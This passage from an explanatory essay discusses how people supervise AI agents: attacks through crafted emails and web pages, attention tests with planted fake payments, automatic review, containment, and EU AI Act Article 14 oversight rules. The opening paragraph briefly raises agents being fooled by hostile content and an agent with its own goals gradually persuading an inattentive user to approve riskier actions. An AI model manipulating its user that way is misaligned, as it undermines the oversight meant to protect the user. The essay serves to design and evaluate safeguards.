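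Attackers also write emails and web pages specifically to fool agents, whereas road hazards are rarely meant to deceive anyone. Attackers can adapt to whatever the gate checks, so a rule that has stopped every past attack may fail against the next one. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

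At least one of the differences makes supervision easier. A carmaker can't put a stopped car on a highway to test whether a driver is awake, but an agent's developer can safely test a supervisor's attention with a fake payment request, provided the software can never carry it out.

### Where to spend the user's attention

The argument for verifying attention more strictly is that users have information the software lacks. For example, no reviewer can tell from an invoice whether the business owner ordered the printing. The dialog experiments also suggest that people notice more when they have to handle the details. But strict checks are too slow for routine use, and programmers already bypass much simpler prompts. At 20 seconds each, checking all 64 actions in the owner's day would take 21 minutes. One participant in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues said that if he had to check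 every step, he would "rather do it myself."

Automatic review and containment need no attention from the user. In Anthropic's tester study, the automatic reviewer far outperformed people. Containment can help even when both the reviewer and the user miss a mistake. If the business owner lets her agent pay only from an account with $3,000 in it and no overdraft, a bad payment can't cost her more than that. But automatic reviewers often have trouble determining whether the user agreed to a particular action, and Michael and Roesner's findings suggest that users may not know when a reviewer is making the decision.

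A third position is to involve people only in a few consequential decisions. *Toward a Science of Intent* points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action. Approving rules makes good use of limited attention, but someone has to write good rules, and people did this poorly in Yan's experiment. People also may not read prompts carefully even when there are fewer of them.

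These approaches are largely compatible because each suits a different part of the work. In the inbox example, containment limits the worst loss, automatic review covers the routine replies, and a strict check applies only to the new payee. This combination looks better than using any one approach throughout, but nobody seems to have tested it on people doing their own work over a period long enough for habits to form.

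### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but leaves open much of how to provide it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, which is close to the reasoning behind a gate. They must also aim to reduce risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

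The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the law's term for overreliance. The law doesn't require developers to measure whether anyone is paying attention.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that answers customers and pays bills probably wouldn't qualify, but one that screens job applications could.

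The requirements are not yet in force. Legislators postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. They apply to AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys from August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when people understand a system's limits well enough. The EU's rule for cars is much easier to test because it sets a time limit for looking away. A company could meet a similar standard for agents by planting mistakes and reporting how many its staff caught, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

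The law is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, including for law enforcement, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each person independently missed 30 percent of errors, both would miss the same error only 9 percent of the time. But two people often miss the same difficult cases, and studies of visual search have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.
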